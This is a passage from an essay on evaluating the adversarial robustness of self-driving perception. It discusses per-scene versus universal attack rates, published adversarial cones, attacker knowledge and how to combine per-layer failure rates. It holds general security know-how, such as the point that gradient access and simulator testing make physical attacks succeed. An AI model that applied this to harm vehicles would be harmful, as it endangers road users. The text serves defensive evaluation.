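Suppose attackers make one attempt per 10 million hours of driving and J is 1 in 1,000. One attack then succeeds every 10¹⁰ hours, which is ten times better than the target of one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set. If someone publishes the file for the cone and attempts become 1,000 times as common, the same car misses the target by a factor of 100. Attackers have the same effect without making more attempts if they first test the cone in a simulator and place it only where it works, because nearly every attempt then succeeds.

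Shared software makes successful attacks repeatable. If 500 cars of one model pass a cone in a day, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it, the expected number of misses is 0.5, and more than three would be very unlikely. If the cone instead exploits a weakness that all 500 cars share, either none detects it or nearly all do. The expected number may still be 0.5, but only because there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 misses. The first crash would probably lead someone to remove the cone, but copies placed on other roads that morning would still be there.

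The tester should therefore report a second rate alongside J. Let S(a, x) be 1 if attack a defeats every layer in scene x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

J = E[maxₐ S(a, x)] and U = maxₐ E[S(a, x)]

where E is the average over scenes. For J, the attacker may design a new object for each scene. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of rate for judging a defense. For U, one object has to work in as many scenes as possible. U can never exceed J and may be much smaller. If ten cones each work in a different tenth of the scenes, J is 100% and U is 10%.

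U is the better guide to fleet-wide harm. Shi and colleagues focus on attacks of this type because an attacker can build one cheaply and use it on many people at once. A highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash cost them less than $10. Shared software also helps the defender because one update can protect every car, but only after somebody notices the attack.

### Do real attackers know this much?

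The protocol assumes an attacker who knows the entire stack. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing security rule that a system should remain safe even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Critics reply that hardly any real attacker knows that much, so the resulting rates are far too pessimistic.

The argument that sophisticated attacks are unlikely in practice is strongest in network security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can neither inspect an intrusion detector nor query it freely, and that simple changes requiring no knowledge of the model are the more practical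 threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented "real-world" attacks. In some, academics had attacked real products, but it was unclear who else would want to. The paper argues that ordinary measures outside machine learning could have prevented much of the risk. Even Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

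One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that searches without them are often enough to break a published defense. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, and assumes that this would work much like its own gradient-based attack. But for the cone, Cao and colleagues' search without gradients succeeded in only 9% of scenes, compared with 100% for the search that used them. Knowledge of the networks made that difference, so a car is safer if its software stays secret. The printed patterns mostly failed on commercial cars, which also supports the critics.

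An attacker can study a car more easily than an intrusion detector. Anyone can buy a model sold to the public, take it apart and test objects on it in a garage for as long as they like. A robotaxi is harder to obtain, but anyone can watch how it behaves on public roads. Vehicles also stay in use for years, and their makers can't assume that nobody will extract or leak the software in that time. Full-knowledge tests are useful even if nobody attacks, because a deliberate search may find rare failures that random trials would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

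The critics are right that a risk estimate should give weight to less capable attackers, and a manufacturer can reasonably report separate rates for each level of knowledge, but it must not average those rates before multiplying. Suppose one attacker in ten knows the whole stack and can defeat each of three layers in 90% of scenes, the others can defeat each layer in 5%, and the layers are independent for each kind of attacker. The average vulnerability rate is 13.5% per layer, and the product for three layers is about 0.25%. The true average rate at which all three layers fail together is 7.3%, almost 30 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the attackers with full knowledge. An attacker's knowledge is a common cause of failure, like fog, because a software leak weakens every layer at once.
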